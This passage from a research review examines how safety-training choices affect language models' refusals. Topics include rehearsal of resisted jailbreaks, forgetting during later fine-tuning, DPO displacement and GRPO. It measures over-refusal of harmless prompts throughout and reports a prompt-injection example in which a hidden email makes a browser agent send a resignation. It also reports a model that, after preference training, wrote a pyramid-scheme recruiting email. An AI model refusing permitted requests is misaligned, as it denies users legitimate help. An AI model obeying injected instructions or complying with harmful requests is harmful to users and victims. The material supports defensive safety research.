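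Commercial developers say less about their rules. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's approach for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and acts on a user's behalf. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the inbox leads the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

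OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to find such attacks, and trains new versions of the agent against this attacking model, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". That training could still include resisted attacks, but OpenAI doesn't say how it treats them. It also gives no figures for robustness or for ordinary tasks that the agent wrongly abandons.

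The user's request is harmless in a prompt injection attack, so the right response is to ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task. A record of an agent doing this is an example of both resistance and useful work. Training on it should therefore carry less risk of over-refusal than training on refused jailbreaks, though the agent could still learn to ignore legitimate instructions in the documents it reads.

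### All the attacks or only the failures

None of these studies compares two training sets that differ only in whether they include resisted attacks. Yin and colleagues come closest, because they also trained on all 40,000 of their examples and on two subsets meant to contain only unsafe cases, one selected by keyword matching and the other by a safety classifier. The table shows attack success rates for two DeepSeek reasoning models, first the 8-billion-parameter model and then the 7-billion-parameter one. JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests, and the WildJailbreak test contains disguised ones.

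| Training set | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Unsafe cases by keyword | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% |
| Unsafe cases by classifier | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
| Largest drops in refusal score | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |

On disguised attacks, training on the full set gave the lowest attack success rate for both models. On plain requests, it did better than the keyword subset for one model and worse for the other. Yin and colleagues describe the results from 700 examples as comparable to those from the full set. This is fair as a statement about efficiency, but on WildJailbreak, three times as many attacks succeeded against one model with the 700 examples as with the full set, and six times as many against the other.

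The result is some evidence against discarding the examples that the filters labeled safe, but it has two serious weaknesses. Training passed through each set once, so the full set gave the model nearly twice as many updates as the keyword subset and about seven times as many as the classifier subset. The extra robustness could come from longer training. Yin and colleagues also didn't measure refusal of harmless prompts. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the models with the lowest attack success rates refused at least 74% of look-alikes, so a model with a rate of 1% or 2% could also be refusing many harmless prompts.

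Training on the larger sets did reduce general ability slightly more. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on everything, and by 1.0 and 0.7 points after training on the 700 examples. The number of updates could equally explain the difference.

The comparison also has no random set of the same size, so it is unclear how much the selection of those 700 mattered. Small sets can change a model a great deal without careful selection. When Kang and colleagues trained on 100 random attacks instead of 50, explicit refusals on WildJailbreak rose from 125 to 461 out of 2,000.

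## Are refusals lost if later training leaves them out?

A model may stop refusing attacks it already resisted if later training leaves them out, because that training changes the weights that produce the refusals, even when its examples have nothing to do with safety. Researchers call the loss of earlier behaviour during later training catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing examples of the earlier behaviour into the new data.

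### How harmless data can weaken a refusal

Let *s* be the model's score for refusing a particular attack. A small training step on some other example, with loss ℓ, changes *s* by about

−η ∇*s* · ∇ℓ,

where η is the learning rate. The refusal is unaffected only if the two gradients are perpendicular. If the step that improves the new example also lowers *s*, the refusal weakens, and nothing in the new data corrects it.

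Such conflicts are likely because most fine-tuning data consists of requests paired with answers. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to begin its response with the opening words of an answer, and Qi and colleagues found that the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also distinguishes harmless content from the harmful weight changes it can cause. Some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues, who picked harmless examples whose activations or gradients resembled those of harmful data and found that training on them weakened safety.

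Forgetting also makes easy examples more useful for training. An attack that the model refuses 98% of the time gives a push of only 0.02 towards refusal. If unrelated training lowers *s* by 2, the refusal rate drops to 87% and the push grows to 0.13. The earlier estimate that never-failed attacks supply less than 2% of the training signal therefore applies to the model before training, but may not hold a thousand steps later.

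### A control run with only harmless prompts

As a control, Gupta and colleagues trained each model only on ordinary harmless prompts and tested it after about 1,200 and 2,400 prompts. The first three rows show attack success, and the last row shows how often the model refused benign look-alikes.

| Test | 8B: start | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3B: start | 1,200 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 1.1% | 6.8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 16.6% |
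| WildJailbreak | 11.5% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 20.1% | 11.8% | 15.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 3.2% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| WildJailbreak look-alikes | 22.4% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 14.3% | 17.6% | 15.2% |

The ClearHarm results are direct evidence that a model can lose refusals nobody targeted. Only 1.1% of these requests succeeded against the 8B model at the start, so at least five in six of its later failures were on requests it had resisted at first. The results for jailbreaks are less clear. The 8B model became slightly less resistant to WildJailbreak, while the 3B model became considerably more resistant and stayed more resistant than at the start even with twice the data.

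The results may be mixed partly because the control was an unusually mild test. Its training targets were the model's own answers, sampled at temperature 1. As with self-generated refusals, the gradients from such samples cancel on average at the start of training, so the data did not push the weights in a consistent direction. Much of the change could be random drift, which may affect different tests differently, and each model had only one training run. Training on a new task with answers from another source would push the weights more consistently.

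The control therefore supports only the claim that harmless training can erode refusals of plain harmful requests. It doesn't show that refusals of jailbreaks generally erode, or that adding the resisted attacks to the training would have prevented the losses.

### What new tasks do to refusals

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the more common case, in which developers train a model on new tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, summaries of German text and science questions, one after another, with 5,000 examples of each. They tried all six task orders and tested the models on 240 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

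Attack success rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's rate was 10.4% after training on the science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A test after one round of harmless training can therefore miss damage that appears in a later round.

The models also stopped refusing many harmless requests. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. The training seems to have made the models more compliant in general, not just with harmful requests.

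*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses after fine-tuning on a single task. Attack success against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on maths problems, to 18.5% after database queries and to 30.9% after summaries of conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model, it rose from 0% to 12.4% after training on the database queries.

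### Rehearsing refusals or matching the old model

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also ran the closest available test of rehearsal with resisted attacks. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The safety examples were 350 plain harmful requests that the starting model had already refused and 150 benign look-alikes that it had answered.

They used the 500 examples in two ways. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own responses. The other, distillation, penalised the squared difference between the scores that the model in training and a frozen copy of the original gave each possible next token. The table shows averages over three of the six task orders, first for Mistral and then for Llama.

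| Treatment of the 500 examples | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | OR-Bench-hard prompts refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new tasks | 52.1%, 5.8% | 13.0%, 72.4% | 4.8%, 4.8% |
| Left out | 69.6%, 38.3% | 3.9%, 11.1% | 2.8%, 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the responses | 1.0%, 1.2% | 66.4%, 77.2% | 28.0%, 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7%, 4.9% | 18.1%, 74.9% | 7.9%, 4.5% |
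| Both | 7.1%, 1.4% | 60.5%, 72.3% | 17.3%, 10.5% |

Fine-tuning on the responses preserved the old refusals and made Mistral far more robust than it had been at the start, but also far more likely to refuse harmless requests. This may not conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B gained nothing from its own refusals of attacks it already resisted. The refusals here came from the dataset, so their gradients would not cancel even if Mistral always refused. The filter also appears to have relied on one stored response per prompt, and Mistral answered over half of the HarmBench requests, so some of the 350 "resisted" requests may well have succeeded on another try.

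Distillation is closer to rehearsal in the strict sense, because its penalty starts at zero and grows only as the model moves away from the original. It kept both models near their starting points, so it also preserved their faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. A developer who is happy with the current model should prefer distillation to fine-tuning on refusals, but one who wants to fix the model's failures also needs other data.

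Neither treatment noticeably hurt performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average score on code stayed between 53 and 54 in all conditions, so a developer who tracked only task scores would have missed the jump in over-refusal. The study didn't test jailbreaks, and it didn't compare these 350 requests with an equal number that had succeeded. It shows that safety examples can offset forgetting, but not that resisted ones work best.

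### Preserving refusals without rehearsing them

Penalties for moving away from the starting model can work without any stored refusals. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared two of them on a LLaMA2-7B model that they had safety-trained themselves. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

Σ (λ/2) *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ⁰ its value after safety training, *F*ᵢ an estimate of its importance for safety, and λ the strength of the penalty. Learning without forgetting instead keeps the model's last-layer activations on the new task's examples close to those of the safety-trained model. The table compares their attack success rates with those of distillation on stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data.

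| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Distillation on safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Learning without forgetting prevented most of the damage even though the later training contained no refusals. This is the best evidence against the claim that later training must include refusals for the model to keep refusing. However, the model solved 20.4% of the maths problems instead of 24.8%. With distillation, it solved 22.0%.

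The method may also cause less over-refusal. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, models trained with it refused 1.4% to 3.0% of harmless test prompts, compared with 8.9% to 16.1% for distillation. These figures warrant some caution because the method's three attack success rates are identical to the decimal in the runs with and without harmful data, which may be a copying error. The method also failed when a fifth of the data was harmful, with attack success rising sharply to 55.6%.

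Developers use similar penalties to protect other behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), for example, limits how much the model's behaviour changes on benign exchanges, to preserve general capabilities.

Another option is to remove the damaging examples from the new data. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) scored each example by whether its activations in three other models looked more like those of unsafe or safe responses. When four models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, between 24.2% and 62.0% of harmful requests succeeded against them. Removing the examples that scored closest to unsafe responses before fine-tuning cut this to between 8.8% and 17.2%, whereas removing examples at random barely helped.

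### Refusals in the circuit breakers' retain set

An older method aimed to protect existing refusals while training changed other behaviour. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations on harmful text pointed in a different direction from before, which usually made harmful answers break down into nonsense. A second set of examples, the retain set, kept activations on other text, including existing refusals, close to their original values.

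For both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the retain set contained ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts. Zou and colleagues added refusals only for Llama-3, because Mistral had no refusal training to protect. When they left the refusals out for Llama-3, the average success rate across six attacks fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, also fell.

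Rehearsing refusals therefore made this model slightly less robust, possibly because leaving them out let the disruption spread to more of its responses to harmful requests. The retain set was partly meant to preserve the model's ability to refuse properly, but the ablation can't show whether it did, because nonsense counts as a failed attack just as a refusal does.

### How few examples are enough

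Studies that varied the number of safety examples suggest that rehearsal needs tens or hundreds of them, not thousands. Alssum and colleagues tried 50, 150 and 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 training examples, a tenth of which were harmful. Attack success was 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With distillation and 50 safety examples it was 3.5%, and using 150 or 250 lowered it only slightly further, to 2.4% and 2.3%.

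Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) needed more safety examples in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added them to 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They chose the safety examples either at random or from refusals of harmful requests spread evenly across types of harm. Without any safety examples, about 58% of attacks succeeded.

| Safety examples | Random choice | Refusals spread across harms |
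|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The gains shrank after about 250 examples, and over-refusal rose with the larger sets. The main model appears to have been the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training to forget, so the training mostly taught refusal for the first time. That probably takes more examples than maintaining it.

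Repairing a model after the damage may take even fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues trained each of their damaged open-weight models ten times on a single refusal, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. For all three harmless tasks, this cut attack success against the Llama 3 model to 0%, lower than before any fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks. GPT-4.1 returned to its original 0% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allowed. For Mistral-7B, the rate ended at 16% to 19%, still high but below its starting rate of 23.6%.

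The chosen refusal was a stock apology followed by a reminder to follow security guidelines. Repeating this template in training could make the model refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues' main tests would not detect this because they cover harmful requests, task accuracy and general ability.

### Holding resisted attacks back as a test

If a few hundred examples are enough for rehearsal, a developer with thousands of resisted attacks can use most of them for regression testing, the software practice of checking that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The developer would rerun these attacks after each round of training and count how many now succeed. The 2,607 prompts that never produced a harmful answer from Gupta and colleagues' 8B model would be natural candidates.

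The comparison must start with fresh answers from the old model, because attacks selected for having no recorded failures include some that the model resisted by chance. Based on the published distribution of harmful rates, if a developer kept every attack that the 8B model resisted in a single rollout, the unchanged model would fail on about 6% of them when retested. A developer who used the original record as the baseline would mistake these failures for forgetting. For prompts that the model resisted in all 64 rollouts, the expected failure rate is only about 0.3%.

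With a reliable set, one rollout on each of many prompts can detect fairly small changes. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts with an average harmful rate of 0.3%, and investigates if eight or more fail. An unchanged model should produce about three failures and trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time. If training raises the average rate to 1%, the test has a 78% chance of catching the change, and at 2% it almost certainly will. This assumes an accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would add about ten false failures, but people can check the few answers it flags.

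The developer can't use the same attacks for both training and testing. A model trained on a refusal may reproduce it for that exact prompt but fail on similar ones, so passing would be weak evidence about whether the model kept the refusals that training left out. Reworded copies cause the same problem, because if the training set has a crime-novel request about a neighbour's email and the test has the same scene with a colleague's email, the model can pass by recognising the scene. The developer should therefore split attacks into training and test sets by both harmful aim and framing before training begins.

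Researchers already take some precautions to keep training data separate from test data. Zhang and colleagues checked that their candidate refusals didn't overlap with their test sets. Zou and colleagues discarded harmful training examples that shared too much wording with HarmBench, though a filter based on wording can miss a paraphrase. They also used XSTest for training and measured over-refusal on a different collection of real conversations, where circuit breakers raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%.

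A regression test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Mistral model trained on refusals would probably have passed a test made only of harmful requests, even though it refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless ones. When a held-out attack succeeds, the developer may want to train on it, but then has to remove it and its close variants from the test set.

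## Can two refusals be ranked against each other in preference training?

Preference training needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, but a model that always resists an attack produces only refusals. A developer can still rank two refusals, for instance by preferring the one with the clearer reason. But training on such rankings can make the model comply with requests it used to refuse.

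The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains on pairs of responses directly, without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning often uses. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*⁺ and a dispreferred response *y*⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β*m*), with *m* = log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)].

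Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The margin *m* measures how much the preferred response has gained in probability relative to the dispreferred one since training began. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how large the margin must be before the loss becomes small.

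The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. In this invented case, the preferred refusal loses half its probability and the other refusal loses nine-tenths:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 40% | 20% |
| Dispreferred refusal | 30% | 3% |
| All other responses | 30% | 77% |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred response's probability during preference training. It is harmless if the probability moves to other good refusals and dangerous if it moves to harmful answers, but the loss is the same in both cases.

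DPO also lacks a safeguard that supervised fine-tuning has, which is that the gradient towards refusing shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse. DPO scales each pair's gradient by σ(−β*m*), which is one half for every pair at the start of training because *m* is zero. An attack the model never fails on therefore starts with the same weight as one it often fails on.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

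In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect with one-word answers. They asked small models whether they would say certain things, and used DPO on one prompt at a time to train a model to prefer one word to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest fall in the probability of "No" was, on average, from 85% to 1%. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points across the eight runs with a stable loss.

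This reversal was temporary. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which is a separate token. In Gemma-2B, "No" usually gained probability over the whole run, and words like "yes" were rarely among those that gained the most. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can therefore push it towards "Yes", but it may not favor "Yes" by the end of training.

The cause is the similarity of the two words. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and it has another list of the same length for each token. To score a token as the next word, it multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction

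*W*(No) − *W*(Never),

where *W* is a token's list. Whatever the two words share, such as negative meaning, cancels out. What remains is whatever sets them apart, and an unrelated or opposite word may have more of that than "No" does.

Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for negative meaning and one for plainness. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (0, 2), and a small step of 0.1 in that direction gives these results:

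| Token | List | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +0.2 | 60% | 58% |
| Never | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 10% | 6.5% |
| Yes | (−1, 2) | +0.4 | 30% | 35.5% |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about nine times as likely as "Never", up from six, but "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost. Real training also changes the tokens' own lists, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

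### Measuring the similarity of two responses

With longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings at each step. Let *S*⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and let *S*⁻ be the same sum for the dispreferred response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

⟨*S*⁺, *S*⁻⟩ − ‖*S*⁺‖²,

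where ⟨*S*⁺, *S*⁻⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖*S*⁺‖² does the same for *S*⁺ with itself. In words, CHES is the preferred response's overlap with the dispreferred one, minus its overlap with itself. A higher score means more similar responses and predicts more displacement. Long dispreferred responses tend to raise the score, so for safety data Razin and colleagues used a version with averages in place of sums.

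The CHES score simplifies the full theory, in which each product of two embeddings has its own coefficient, which can be negative. CHES sets them all to one. Still, when Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, the subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so two refusals can share few words and still be too similar.

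### Models that ranked their own refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two moderately safe models refuse more. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and used 85% of them for training. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself at temperature 1. If only one was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both were refusals or neither was, they used a reward model to choose between them. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

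One pass of DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Before training, Llama had twice declined, in nearly the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After training on those two refusals and the other pairs, it wrote the email. The training data included no harmless requests that might have encouraged the model to be more helpful.

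Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, even though the gradients from two random samples of the same model cancel on average at the first step, as they do when a model trains on its own refusals. But a batch of 32 pairs leaves a random remainder, and RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, scales up small gradients much as Adam does. That may be enough to move a model away from refusing.

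Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. The second replaced the model's own responses with human-labelled refusals and non-refusals from a range of models. The third kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The middle column shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses, first for Gemma and then for Llama.

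| Training | Preferred responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2, −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| All pairs, with supervised term | +20.2, +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6, +24.9 | Did not fall |
| Least similar 5% | −45.7, −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Training on the filtered pairs made the recorded refusals less likely, but the models refused more often. Much of the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. Developers should therefore measure how often the model refuses, because they can't infer this from the loss or from the likelihood of the recorded refusals.

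The filter kept only about 18 pairs. At a batch size of 32, that amounts to a single update, compared with about twelve for the full set. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that, refusals fell again. The model may simply have had few real contrasts to offer. If Llama refused 74.4% of the time and more than 70% of its pairs were two refusals, at most about 9% could have paired a refusal with a non-refusal. (This is a rough estimate, since the refusal rate comes from a lower temperature than the pairs do.)

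Pairs of the same type were usually more similar, as measured by CHES score, than mixed pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusals fell about as much as with the full set. Refusals fell even when no pair contained one, which suggests that similarity was the cause. In the non-refusal pairs, the preferred answers also became less likely, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that marking compliant answers as preferred taught the model to comply.

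The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models had 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were mostly plain harmful requests, not disguised attacks. Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which was five times higher for the models' own pairs than for the human-labelled ones. They found the same pattern with a related loss called IPO but did not test reinforcement learning. They don't claim that the harmful form of displacement is universal.

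### Displacement without a loss of refusals

More recent work confirms that DPO often makes preferred responses less likely, but this doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) used an existing set of safety preferences to train models from eight families that could follow instructions but had no earlier safety training. DPO greatly reduced attack success but increased over-refusal and made ordinary answers worse. They tracked likelihoods in Gemma 2 and found that the preferred responses became much less likely. Razin and colleagues started from models that already refused and built preference pairs from those models' own responses, so the pairs contained far less information about when to refuse.

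Cherednichenko and Klypa also tested SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels. It swaps a pair's order if only the preferred response is unsafe, and drops the pair if both responses are unsafe. It keeps pairs of two refusals, so it would not protect a developer who samples mostly resisted attacks. In their tests, SafeDPO had much the same strengths and weaknesses as DPO.

Their own method, Suan, penalises any change in the likelihood of either response, which limits displacement. It came close to DPO's safety with less over-refusal. However, its weighting is poorly suited to resisted attacks. The push on each pair is proportional to

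σ(log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − 1)

at their preferred setting. This is 0.27 for two equally likely refusals, but only 0.004 if the refusal is 100 times as likely as the harmful answer. Two refusals could therefore get far more weight than a real contrast that the model already ranks correctly.

Other remedies try to make better use of difficult pairs. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how strongly training acts on each of the two responses, and reports better safety with competitive general ability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that dropping similar pairs wastes information. Its method makes small random changes to the model, checks which ones make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and combines the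 results into one update. The method improved scores on general chat tests, but those tests don't measure whether it preserves refusals.

Even if a training method avoided displacement entirely, a pair of refusals would teach the model only which refusal is better. A developer who wants better wording can instead use supervised fine-tuning on the better refusal, which doesn't push the model away from a similar refusal.

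### Finding a harmful answer to pair with the refusal

Pairing a refusal with a harmful rollout teaches the model which outcome is right. Two refusals have the same outcome, so they aren't a near miss, however similar they look. A developer's chance of finding a harmful rollout depends on the prompt's harmful rate and the number of samples. The table gives the chance of getting at least one harmful and one safe response.

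| Harmful rate | 2 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

With two rollouts per prompt, an attack that works one time in five would give two safe responses 64% of the time. More sampling makes it more likely to get a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, unless the model always resists the attack. Even with 64 rollouts per prompt, 2,612 of Gupta and colleagues' 5,000 prompts gave no such pair for Llama-3-8B.

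With more sampling, the judge also wrongly flags more refusals, and a pair built from one of these mistakes consists of two refusals. People should therefore check any prompt that has only one flagged rollout. A CHES filter might also catch some of the mistakes.

For a prompt with no harmful rollout, the developer can borrow a harmful answer from another model. Razin and colleagues' human-labelled pairs show that borrowed responses can work, though they did not test whether these responses increased over-refusal. The target model may also be very unlikely to write the borrowed answer already, so making it even less likely may change little.

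The same problem can limit real contrasts, such as a refusal paired with a harmful answer. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO's push on the refusal shrinks as the margin grows, even if the refusal is still not very likely. Suppose a harmful answer has 300 tokens and training makes each of them 15% less likely. If the refusal's probability hasn't changed, the margin is about 50, and at β = 0.1 the push has fallen to about 1/75 of its initial size. The model has become less likely to write that exact text, but may be just as likely to give the same help in other words.

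Results from pairing refusals with harmful answers vary widely. Irpan and colleagues' preference training stopped attacks about as well as supervised fine-tuning. But in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (2025), DPO on such pairs lowered attack success only from 67.4% to 63.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 65.1% to 61.7% for a DeepSeek model. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests that look benign and misuse connected software tools. The best DPO-trained model still failed a strict refusal test on two-thirds of the attacks.

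Pairs for harmless prompts can pull the other way. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, first fine-tuned models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. They then used DPO with 10,000 harmful prompts, for which a refusal was the better response, and 10,000 harmless ones, for which a refusal was the worse response. These are the four models with direct before-and-after measurements:

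| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Three models refused fewer harmful prompts even though every harmful pair had a real contrast. The harmless pairs, which penalise refusing, are a likely cause, but the study can't separate their effect from that of displacement. Llama moved in the opposite direction on both measures, so a set of pairs that suits one model may not suit another.

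### Preference-trained models under attack

Preference-trained models often resist attacks better than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether preference training is the reason. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, attacked both kinds with triggers, which are strings of tokens that a search algorithm tunes to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain them. After 100 search steps, the triggers had raised attack success by at least 40 percentage points for the models with only supervised fine-tuning, but not at all for two preference-trained models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B.

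These models also differed in size, data and the amount of safety work behind them. Several of the preference-trained ones had gone through extensive testing by human attackers. Meade and colleagues made one controlled comparison, training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Preference training showed no advantage, since triggers broke both versions about equally fast and equally often. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well, which is possible.

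Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to ordinary user conversations. The resulting model was almost as safe as the preference-trained models on plain harmful requests, but triggers broke it within the first few search steps. It might have become more robust if it had also been trained on refusals of jailbreaks.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both in sequence became more robust as the number of examples of each jailbreak grew. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO robustly refused harmful requests and had high accuracy on safe ones.

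## What does reinforcement learning take from an attack the model always refuses?

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own newly generated responses, so the developer supplies attack prompts but no recorded refusals. The effect of an attack the model always refuses depends on how the developer scores the refusals. If they all get the same score, the attack contributes almost nothing to training. If some score higher than others, the model learns to write refusals more like the higher-scoring ones, but its decision to refuse hardly changes.

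Both results follow from group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The model writes *G* rollouts.
2. A judge or a program gives each rollout a reward, *r*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
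4. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose *G* is 8, a refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer scores 0.

| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight refusals | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Seven refusals, one harmful answer | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
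| One refusal, seven harmful answers | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Eight harmful answers | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

When σ is zero, GRPO sets every advantage to zero. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore treats a group of eight refusals exactly like a group of eight harmful answers.

### How often a group contains a contrast

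If an attack's harmful rate is *p*, the chance that a group contains both refusals and harmful answers is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

When 2% of the model's responses to an attack are harmful, only about 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain both harmful and safe responses. GRPO's reward signal comes from differences within a group, so it automatically leaves out attacks the model resists in every rollout. An attack counts again as soon as one rollout produces a harmful response.

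The next table also shows how hard training pushes the model towards refusing, assuming each rollout is a single decision between refusing and complying. A group of eight with *k* harmful answers gives a push of √(*k*(8 − *k*)) / 8. The last column gives the push from supervised fine-tuning on one refusal, which equals the harmful rate. Developers use different learning rates for the two methods, so the values are best compared within each column.

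| Harmful rate | Groups of eight with a contrast | Average push, GRPO | Push, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2% | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
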